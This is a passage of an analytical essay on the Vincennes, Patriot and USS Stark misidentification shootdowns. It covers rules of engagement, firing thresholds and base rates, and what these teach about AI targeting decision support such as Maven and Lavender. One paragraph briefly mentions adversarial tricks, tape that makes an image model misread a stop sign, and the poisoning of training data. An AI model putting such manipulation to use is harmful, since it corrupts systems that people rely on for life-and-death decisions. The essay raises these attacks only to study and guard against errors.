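That pessimism is well founded about keeping crews alert, which was Vane's question, but inattention does not seem to have caused either shootdown in 2003. Both crews were watching the track and believed a missile was coming at them. They knew too little about how the computer could be wrong, and the crew in the F/A-18 case also knew too little about what it would do when the launchers came to ready. Training can teach both, although a crew with a minute or less may not have time to use what it learned.

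## Rules of engagement and the threshold for firing

Even a well-trained crew may have only a minute to act on a label it cannot confirm. Its response then depends largely on the assumptions in its rules of engagement. The official inquiries found that Rogers in 1988 and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had both complied with their rules.

### The Gulf rules in 1988

According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, a ship had to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers concluded that the approaching aircraft was showing hostile intent, so he could fire without being certain what it was.

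Standing orders set out how to test a contact's intentions. If the contact ignored radio calls, the ship was to get its attention in other ways, such as locking on with a fire-control radar, shooting flares or firing warning shots. If the contact kept closing and the commander judged an attack imminent, he had a right and a responsibility to defend his ship. The orders included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

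In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of her crew. Crowe wrote that commanders then received revised rules, which emphasised that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. But the rules in force when the missiles hit the Stark already included the sentence about a first attack, according to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's 1987 investigation, released by the US Navy (2018). As far as the unclassified documents show, the revision changed the emphasis of the rules more than what a captain was allowed to do.

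The task force's instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" concerned identity and did not by itself permit anyone to fire. But it put the burden of proof on the aircraft, which had to do something to lose the label. Under the standing orders, the most serious threat was a suicide attack, expected from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment, so an airliner could not clear itself by flying normally.

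### Unanswered warnings as evidence

Crowe listed the unanswered radio warnings among the problems that Rogers could not discount. Like a missing IFF reply, an unanswered warning was evidence of hostile intent only to the extent that attackers stay silent more often than airliners do.

Silence on the military distress frequency did almost nothing to distinguish Iranian military aircraft from airliners. The task force briefed arriving ships that neither would answer there, though an Iranian patrol plane did reply to the Vincennes's challenge that morning. The Vincennes sent five of its nine warnings to the airliner on this frequency.

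Silence on the international frequency was stronger evidence of an attack, because a notice issued after the Stark attack had told pilots in the region to listen to it. But the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to listen. As an invented example, suppose 95 per cent of attackers and 80 per cent of climbing airliners would fail to answer a warning. One unanswered warning would then multiply the odds of an attack by only about 1.2. Three more would add very little, since a pilot who is not listening misses all four.

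One paragraph of the standing orders let the commander move on to self-defence if he was "confident that the warning has been received". Fogarty wrote that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away, so a commander could never strictly meet this condition if the aircraft stayed silent and kept coming. The paragraph on self-defence required only that the ship had given a warning. Fogarty's published opinions do not discuss the difference.

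Even a pilot who heard a warning had reason to hesitate. On 8 June 1988, British Airways Flight 147 was landing at Dubai when the USS Halyburton ordered it to turn. The pilot obeyed and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised.

### Did the F-14 label matter?

Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way even if it had not been labeled an F-14. The rules partly support this view, because permission to fire depended on hostile intent, which an unidentified aircraft could also show. Crowe also wrote that Rogers could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof came.

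However, the default label did not usually lead to firing. The Iranian patrol plane had it too, but was 64 miles away, and its crew promised to keep clear. A better comparison comes from the month before the shootdown, when American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. Seven were to F-14s. Fogarty's report mentions no shots at any of these aircraft, so even a correct F-14 label was not enough to make a ship fire. Unlike them, the Iranian airliner kept flying towards a ship that was in a battle.

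That seems to support Crowe, since it suggests that behaviour mattered more than identity, but the F-14 label changed how people interpreted the behaviour. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. That is mildly reassuring in an unknown aircraft with a civilian IFF code, but not in a supposed F-14, because an F-14 can attack with its radar off. Fogarty listed this among the main grounds for the decision to fire. At least three of the 16 grounds on his list depended directly on the belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

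Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Less, also received the F-14 identification and could not check it himself. When he agreed to the engagement, he considered that identification, the aircraft's inbound course, and his own instruction to the ship to warn it. Rogers did not need his consent to fire in self-defence, but Less might have asked more questions if nobody had identified the aircraft.

Crowe is therefore right that the rules would have allowed Rogers to fire without the label, but he does not show that Rogers would have done so. Fogarty had recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist evidently saw a problem with the default label, because he ordered a correction to the task force's instruction that "all" tracks from Iran be labelled assumed enemies.

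### Patriot's self-defence rule

On the Vincennes, the captain still had to judge whether an "assumed enemy" had shown hostile intent. Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles left the crew much less to judge. A missile flying at a battery is already an attack, so once the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew took both its identity and its hostile intent from that classification. They could not radio a warning to a missile or wait for it to turn away.

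The Ministry of Defence summary says the rules were "not robust enough" to prevent this, but does not say what a better rule would have been. The Army could have required a second source before a battery fired, but this battery was poorly connected to every other source. It could also have forbidden firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles unless intelligence showed that Iraq was likely to use them. That would have protected the Tornado, but it would have exposed crews if the intelligence was wrong.

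The Army later restricted automatic fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. This restriction would not have covered either aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, because it depends on the computer's label, and the computer had labelled both as missiles.

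### The firing threshold

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile. Let F be the loss from hitting a friend or a civilian, and A the loss from sparing an attacker. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × A. A commander who wants to minimise losses should therefore fire when

p / (1 − p) > F / A

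The left side is the odds that the track is hostile. The right side is the threshold for firing, which depends on the stakes rather than the evidence. The table gives three examples that count only deaths.

| Loss from hitting a friend or civilian | Loss from sparing an attacker | Fire if the probability of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 290, as on Flight 655 | 37, as on the Stark | 89% |
| Equal | Equal | 50% |
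| 2, as in the Tornado | 10 soldiers (invented figure) | 17% |

These are simplifications. A captain does not know who is aboard an unidentified aircraft, and one who expects to lose his whole ship would set A far above 37. Strictly, A should be the loss that firing would prevent, which is smaller if either the interceptor or the attacker might miss. Governments also consider political consequences that do not depend on the number of dead.

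Rules of engagement set in advance, without numbers, how a captain should weigh the risk of being hit against the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft. An order not to absorb a first attack gives great weight to the harm of being hit, while a requirement for positive identification means the captain must be highly confident that the contact is hostile before firing. The Gulf rules contained both, and captains had to decide between them by judging hostile intent.

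The comparison also helps with Crowe's argument. A default label adds no evidence, so it should not change p. An F-14 identification raises p and also lowers F, because a captain who is sure he faces a fighter no longer considers the passengers he might kill.

### Waiting for one more observation

A commander can also wait for another observation. Waiting is worthwhile if the observation could change his decision and its expected benefit exceeds the added risk from the delay.

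Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is 60 per cent likely and that F and A both equal 1. Firing at once has an expected loss of 0.4. Now suppose one more look would correctly clear 80 per cent of friendly aircraft but would wrongly clear 10 per cent of attackers. If the commander waits and fires only on a track that the look fails to clear, his expected loss is:

- 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 from friendly aircraft that he still shoots down
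- 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from attackers that he wrongly spares

The total is 0.14, so the observation is worth 0.26 before he accounts for the harm done by delay. That harm comes from attackers he still fires at, but later than he would have without waiting. They make up 54 per cent of all cases (0.6 × 0.9), so waiting is better as long as the delay raises their chance of getting through by less than about 48 percentage points.

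The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case in which waiting would have helped, because the computer would probably have corrected its false missile label. Crews could have better judged how long to hold fire if the Army had told them how quickly the computer tended to correct such labels.

Rogers did wait while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 12. The most striking new information he received was the false report that it was descending, so the extra information probably made his decision worse. Even correct reports might not have stopped him. Crowe discounted the civilian IFF code, the air corridor and the climb because none of them ruled out an attack. If a captain discounts every sign of innocence this way, almost nothing he observes would change his mind, and waiting has very little value.

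### Four thousand friendly aircraft to one missile

The probability p depends heavily on the ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the sky. According to Brookings, the Defense Science Board put that ratio at about 4,000 to 1 for the first 30 days of the Iraq war, based on 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks.

A hypothetical classifier that flags 99 per cent of enemy missiles and only 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft would be a very good system.

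| Object | Number present | Share flagged as a missile | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missile | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Friendly aircraft | 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 |

Of about five flagged tracks, one is hostile, so p is 0.99 / 4.99, or about 20 per cent. Detecting every missile would barely change p, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 71 per cent.

A crew would be far too confident if it expected a label from such an accurate system to be right nearly every time, as most people would. It could make this mistake without any special trust in machines. Yet a 20 per cent chance that the label is right can still justify firing. With the table's figures for the Tornado, where the threshold was 17 per cent, firing would be slightly better than holding fire. Crews cannot safely do much better until the false-alarm rate falls, however cautious they are at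 the console.

The example is not an estimate for Patriot, because sorties are not independent tracks. A sortie can pass several batteries and produce many tracks, or it may never come near one, and a faulty transponder or interfering radars can cause several errors together. The nine attacks were also all by ballistic missiles, so the ratio does not directly apply to tracks labeled as anti-radiation missiles. Nine of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against real missiles, which is much better than one in five, but that record leaves out the false tracks that crews dismissed.

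The right ratio for the Vincennes is even harder to choose. More than a thousand airliners crossed the Gulf each week, which makes an attack look very unlikely. But only ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and nine of them were scheduled for 12:40 local time or later. F-14 patrols from the same airfield had begun at about 10:30 on three of the previous four days. The airliner, running late, took off at 10:17. Someone who knew both schedules might reasonably have started from roughly even odds before looking at the IFF code or the climb. Even odds fall well short of the threshold in the table's first row, so the false evidence that followed could still have been what made firing seem justified.

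### Airspace control measures

Planners can reduce the risk of a mistaken shootdown before a crew sees a track, by keeping friendly aircraft away from the batteries or giving them routes that identify them. In 2003 planners set the return routes without accounting for the Patriot batteries, and the RAF inquiry blamed a breakdown in planning and communication. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but they still failed to coordinate the routes with the batteries.

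The inquiry also found that the instructions for flying without a working IFF were misleading. It recommended closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations in it.

In the Gulf, corridors offered little protection because there were so many of them. Eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the navigable waters, and Iraqi military aircraft had followed such routes on missions to attack ships. Fogarty thought altitude would work better, and proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the water, because a ship would probably not regard an aircraft that high as a threat. Controllers had cleared Flight 655 to only 14,000 feet, so its crew could not have climbed that high while following their instructions.

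### USS Stark and the cost of holding fire

The case of the Stark shows the danger of assuming that an armed aircraft is harmless. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the ship was patrolling international waters when an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew towards the central Gulf. The crew knew it was Iraqi and picked it up on radar at 20:58 local time. At 21:03, when it was 43 miles away, an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait".

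Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The pilot fired his first missile at 21:07 and his second at 21:08, as the ship's crew was sending two radio warnings. Both missiles hit at about 21:09, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

The crew's calm had some basis in past experience. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. On that record alone, the chance that any one mission would hit an American ship was probably below 1 per cent. A captain who fired at every Mirage would have shot down many pilots from a country the United States was tacitly supporting. But the task force had told the Stark's officers that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and the risk was higher than average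 once a fighter had locked its radar on a ship and turned towards her.

The crew also had much less drastic options than firing. Three days earlier, a Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. At 39 miles her crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that her weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards her. Each of these steps does almost no harm if the aircraft is not attacking, so a captain should take them at a far lower probability of attack than he would need to fire. Sharp's investigators concluded that the existing rules were sufficient for the Stark to warn the aircraft and defend herself without taking the first hit. The main remedy was readiness, which did not require a lower threshold for firing.

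A captain weighing his own career after the Stark and Vincennes incidents would have seen more risk in holding fire than in firing. The Stark's captain and her tactical action officer received reprimands and were to leave the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty found no negligence and listed "the Stark incident" among the grounds for Rogers's decision to fire. The Secretary of Defense's memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file records that he ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure Crist had reported. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Stark's officers had left their ship unprepared.

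Rogers had done most of what the Stark's crew failed to do. He had his crew warn the aircraft, point a fire-control radar at it and prepare missiles, but an airliner could detect only the radio calls, and only if its pilot was listening. After the 1987 attack on the Stark, the Iraqis said their pilot heard neither of the ship's warnings and believed he was firing at an Iranian ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*. If so, the Iraqi pilot and the airliner's crew may both have failed to answer because they did not hear the warnings.

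## What carries over to AI decision support and what does not

Aegis and Patriot crews had minutes at most to decide, and they believed something was about to hit them. Most AI decision support is used earlier and further from danger. It uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend targets, often on land, and people in a headquarters decide which to strike. The lessons of 1988 and 2003 apply to such systems only if the same causes of error exist.

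### What current systems do

The US military's main AI decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. One of the fullest public descriptions is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, Palantir's unpublished documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

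Maven's computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons to strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

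Large language models can also answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, suggest what the enemy intends and propose courses of action. "Human approval" can therefore mean accepting a label on an image, a choice of weapon or a plan that a model has drafted. The public demonstrations do not show how a headquarters at war divides these approvals among its staff, or how long anyone spends on each.

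The United States used AI tools in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the tools, which he did not name, sifted data in seconds but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported that he told a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were always in the loop. By 9 April, Central Command had counted more than 13,000 targets struck, 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. The count does not show how many of these targets AI had helped to select.

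*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. CSIS refers to news reports that staff used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven. None of these accounts describes what an officer saw before approving a particular strike.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Klare, The New York Times cited US officials in reporting that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish why the school was hit, and no published inquiry appears to have attributed the strike to an AI error, so the strike is not evidence about automation bias.

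In Gaza, the Israeli military used two tools called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike a target Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues, in their West Point paper, think this was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Both accounts come from journalism rather than an official inquiry. If the second is right, any excess of wrong targets would have come at least partly from the threshold commanders set, which even an operator free of automation bias could not have corrected.

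### The lessons that carry over

#### Showing uncertainty and the grounds for a label

Patriot's screen showed crews a conclusion and hid most of the evidence for it. Maven is better in one respect, because it draws the yellow box on the image itself, so the analyst can examine the same image the model processed. Most people can judge whether a shape is a truck more easily than they can judge a radar track. But this helps mainly with classification. The image may contain little evidence for identification, such as whether the truck belongs to an army or a water company.

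Public descriptions of Maven mention no on-screen measure of confidence, but they are too general to rule one out. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, applies the lesson of the Tornado shootdown to AI. Ruzic proposes that a display showing "92% confident" should also show how far off such scores tend to be, how old the sensor data is, and which sources contributed.

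The first of these proposals addresses a real weakness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 92 per cent of the labels it gives with 92 per cent confidence are right. Developers can check this only against data they already have, so a confidence score may be badly wrong in a new place, and the margin of error shown beside it may be wrong too.

The grounds for a label are harder to show with AI. Engineers could have listed the criteria that the Tornado met, but a neural network has no such list. Software can highlight part of an image or generate a reason, but this may not help. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that the most effective designs push users to verify the output themselves. The mechanism therefore exists in AI decision support, and general research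 supports part of the remedy, but there seems to be no published test of it on military targeting staff.

#### Recording whether a label came from a person or a machine

On the Vincennes, a crew member's guess appeared on the large display beside a computer-generated symbol, where it could be mistaken for the computer's output. With Maven, the opposite mistake is also possible, because a later user may assume that a person identified a target independently when an analyst had only approved a model's label.

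CSIS describes a chain of systems in which a user could easily lose track of where an identification came from. In one of Palantir's examples, an outside AI system detects objects, Maven imports the detections, and a language-model assistant can then answer questions about them. A user reading the assistant's answer may have no way to tell which model first labeled an object a missile launcher, or whether any person checked the label.

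This is an inference from the design, since no published accident shows it. The remedy seems fairly easy to implement, because software can keep a label's history attached to it: the model and version, the person who approved it, and the evidence that person opened. Ruzic wants permanent logs of this kind for investigators. They would also help the user, but only if the screen displayed them.

The Pentagon already requires similar records for software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 tells teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. The guidance also treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes to safety-critical functions. It does not cover target labels, but the same principle would suit them.

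#### Training on the system's known failures

The Army knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles but did not teach its crews about this. Maven has had a comparable weakness. Its vision models were first trained on Middle Eastern imagery, mainly from the American war in Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. When the United States tried to use them to monitor refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, they were of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

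The group cites this as evidence that learned models can fail without warning in a new setting. But people evidently noticed the failure, because they corrected it. A small loss of accuracy would be more dangerous, since staff might keep trusting the model. Instructors can teach staff to expect more mistakes wherever the terrain, season or equipment differs from the training data.

Failures that an enemy causes deliberately are harder to teach. Researchers have made an image-recognition system misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting tape on the sign. An enemy could also corrupt a model's training data. A course can't cover such a weakness until someone discovers it. Ruzic suggests exercises in which the AI gives plausible but wrong advice, which would at least give staff practice in disagreeing with it. The exercises would need to vary, like Patriot's simulator scenarios.

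Instructors also need reports from the field. If no one monitors a system after deployment, there may be no record of its faults for them to teach. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

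#### Adjusting the threshold to the base rate

The lesson about base rates carries over most directly, because the arithmetic is the same for any classifier. A model that works well on a tank column may be used in a city, where military vehicles are rare, and most of the vehicles it flags as military there may be civilian.

The account of Lavender suggests that commanders do set such thresholds. A threshold can also go out of date during a campaign. Once an army has struck or driven away the most obvious targets, a smaller share of the remaining candidates are real targets, so mistakes make up a larger share of those that pass the same threshold. Nobody has published the false-alarm rates that outsiders would need to check whether this has happened with Maven or Lavender.

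Holding fire also usually leads to smaller losses than it does in air defence. A battery that fails to engage an incoming missile may be destroyed within seconds, whereas a headquarters that decides not to strike a building it is unsure about can often reassess it the next day. Commanders should therefore demand stronger evidence before a strike, except when the target is a mobile launcher about to fire.

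Uncrewed systems can raise the threshold for firing further. Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, quoted by Brookings, recommends "tactical patience", in which a machine moves closer to get a better look even though the enemy may destroy it. This suits a drone because nobody is aboard, but it would have been little use to a Patriot crew defending themselves.

#### Keeping independent evidence available

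The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information beyond their own radar and IFF. Maven puts video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map, so its users can compare them. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If they use the time Maven saves them to compare sources, they should catch more errors.

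When analysts rely on the same system, a single error can look like agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two analysts each mistake 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify only 0.25 per cent of the trucks. If both simply accept labels from one model that makes this mistake 5 per cent of the time, both will misidentify 5 per cent, and the second analyst adds no protection. A language model that summarises those labels restates them confidently without adding evidence.

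Ruzic similarly writes that an AI error would recur at every post running the same model, whereas the 2003 failure affected a single battery. Only one battery was affected in the Tornado shootdown, but two batteries confirmed the same false missile in the F/A-18 shootdown. That shootdown is the best evidence that the same error in more than one system can kill people. No published case shows this happening in Maven.

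### Where the comparison breaks down

Several features of AI-supported targeting have no close equivalent in the shootdowns. The table gives each feature's likely effect on over-trust and the basis for that judgment.

| Aegis and Patriot | AI-supported targeting | Effect on over-trust | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Learned models | Probably more | Conjecture, with one known failure in the field |
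| Seconds or minutes, in self-defence | Often hours or days | Less, if staff use the time to check | Inference from the shootdowns |
| One urgent track | Long target lists | Probably more | Research on reliable aids, but not in targeting |
| Error soon discovered | Error may never come to light | Probably more | Conjecture |
| Software that changed slowly | Frequent updates | Could go either way | Conjecture |
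| A bare symbol | A fluent explanation | Probably more | General research on explanations |

#### Learned models

Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts the fixed "if-then" rules of Aegis and Patriot with models whose rules emerge from training. Engineers could in principle trace the cause of an accident with the older systems. This helped investigators of the Tornado shootdown, but not the Patriot crew that had to decide whether to fire. Conventional software was also sometimes hard to diagnose, as the ghost tracks in Kuwait showed.

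The larger difference is in testing. Engineers can read written criteria and see that a descending aircraft might meet them, but with a learned model they have to find such cases by trying examples. The researcher Arthur Holland Michel, quoted by Brookings, warns that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and check the system. Users may therefore trust a model in conditions where nobody has tested it.

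#### Time

Extra time should reduce over-trust, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have seen the computer correct itself if they had waited. Deliberate targeting can provide that time, but commanders may use faster software to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Cooper said that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. The 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran average one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure the time spent on each decision, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war.

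Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and learn little more after seven. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, roughly twelve times the proposed minimum.

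The proposal would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include Patriot. For a planned strike, five seconds is far too short to check whether a building is still in military use. A fixed minimum might stop the most careless approvals, but the time a person needs depends on what they have to check.

#### Long target lists

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Much of the reduction in staff probably came from cutting work such as copying data between systems. But some of those 2,000 people may also have caught mistakes, and a small team has fewer chances to do so.

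Reviewing a list of recommended targets creates an attention problem that neither Patriot crew had in 2003. If 1 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer has to find ten errors among 990 sound targets. Each correct recommendation makes the next one seem less worth checking, which fits the finding that consistently accurate aids produce more automation-bias errors. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives evidence about speed and staffing and none about accuracy.

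#### Feedback

The Patriot force learned quickly that it had shot down allied aircraft, and the crews became warier. But people who approve a strike on a building may never learn that it was a mistake. Maven's users can watch the result through drones and satellites, but a video of a destroyed building shows that the weapon hit its aim point, not that the building was a valid target. Staff may then count mistakes as successes and trust the software more because of them. This is plausible, but nobody outside the military can test it without records of what each target turned out to be.

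#### Updates

Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft persisted through years of upgrades. Developers can correct a learned model much faster, as they did for Ukraine, which should reduce errors. But each update can also introduce new errors, and users who have learned where the old version fails may trust the new version in situations where it now fails.

After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from products they used in its work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Palantir says its software can work with different models, so Maven's users might keep the same screen while the language model behind it changed. They would then need to know that what they had learned about the old model's weaknesses might no longer apply.

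Ruzic recommends deciding in advance who may switch off a model that behaves erratically and how staff would keep working without it. The Air Force had to improvise a similar measure in 2003, when it barred Patriot units from firing without its approval.

#### Fluent explanations

A Patriot symbol came with no written justification, but a language model can produce several sentences on why an object is probably a launcher. The text may sound convincing even if it doesn't describe how the vision model reached its label. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems often err by producing plausible but false output rather than by failing obviously. The closest parallel among the shootdowns is Rogers's reliance on a confident adviser who had not checked his console.

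A user can also ask a language model for the evidence against a target, which a Patriot operator could not do with a symbol. The answer would help if it cited records the user could open. If it only supplied more text, the user might feel they had checked the evidence when they had not.

### How the lessons compare with US rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies.

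Patriot's automatic mode fits these categories fairly easily, but Maven does not, because it recommends targets to a person who then orders the strike with a separate weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should change its definitions to treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would cover the stage at which a wrong label enters the process, but it could also put so much ordinary software under review that officials would have little time for the riskiest parts.

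The policy's central standard is an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force. It deliberately does not require a human in the loop for every action. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends this wording because merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The shootdowns support her argument, since people decided to fire on both the airliner and the Tornado. But the word "appropriate" does not specify what a person must see, know and have time to check before approval counts as judgment.

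The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum also replaced a 2024 Biden-era memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and no revised text appears to have been public by early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to the rules.

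A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He summarised the existing safeguards as making sure that weapons work as intended, stay within set areas, can be stopped and resist manipulation. These safeguards overlap with the lesson about known failures, but they do not cover where a label came from, whether two sources are independent, or how the threshold should change with the base rate.

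Congress has considered putting some of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasised human judgment and responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill did not specify what human judgment involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports would help with the feedback problem only if they also covered errors in recommendations that a person had approved.

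For AI more broadly, a 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets as non-binding guidance, including verification and real-time monitoring. Four of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, KJZZ reported. The office responsible for teaching the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300, so it cannot show how common these gaps are.

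The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

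### Could AI reduce misidentification?

On the Vincennes, software that compared the spoken reports with the recorded data could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. In the Gettysburg's strike group, a program could have continuously checked for the conflict between friendly tracks and a supposed missile that the lawyer noticed. Maven already shows friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map as possible targets, the kind of shared picture that the Defense Science Board found missing in 2003.

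The volume of data also limits what people can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to study a single day of the company's imagery. Realistically, much of the data would therefore go unreviewed without AI.

Sometimes a person should leave the machine alone. For example, Kahn writes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable. Too little trust can also cause harm. A 2019 CNA report for the Navy, which listed fratricide among the risks of military AI, warned against both trusting the technology too much and refusing to use it.

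The catapult is a favourable example, though, because the computer performs the same narrow task each time, engineers can test it repeatedly, failures are obvious at once, and nobody is trying to deceive it. Target identification lacks most of these advantages, so success on a carrier deck is weak evidence that a model can tell a military truck from a civilian one in an unfamiliar city.

A lower error rate can still lead to more errors if the number of strikes rises. Suppose staff working by hand strike 100 targets and get 4 per cent wrong, while staff with AI strike 1,000 and get 1 per cent wrong. The AI-assisted staff have a quarter of the error rate but hit ten wrong targets instead of four. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the additional strikes were necessary, which accuracy figures don't measure.

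The shootdowns give stronger support for using AI to object to targets than for using it to find more. A program that only warned of possible friendly aircraft or civilian sites could not add a wrong target to the list. But its false warnings might delay a crew under real attack or teach them to ignore it. Staff might also start treating the lack of a warning as clearance to fire, much as the Gettysburg's crew seem to have trusted their screens to show every friendly aircraft.
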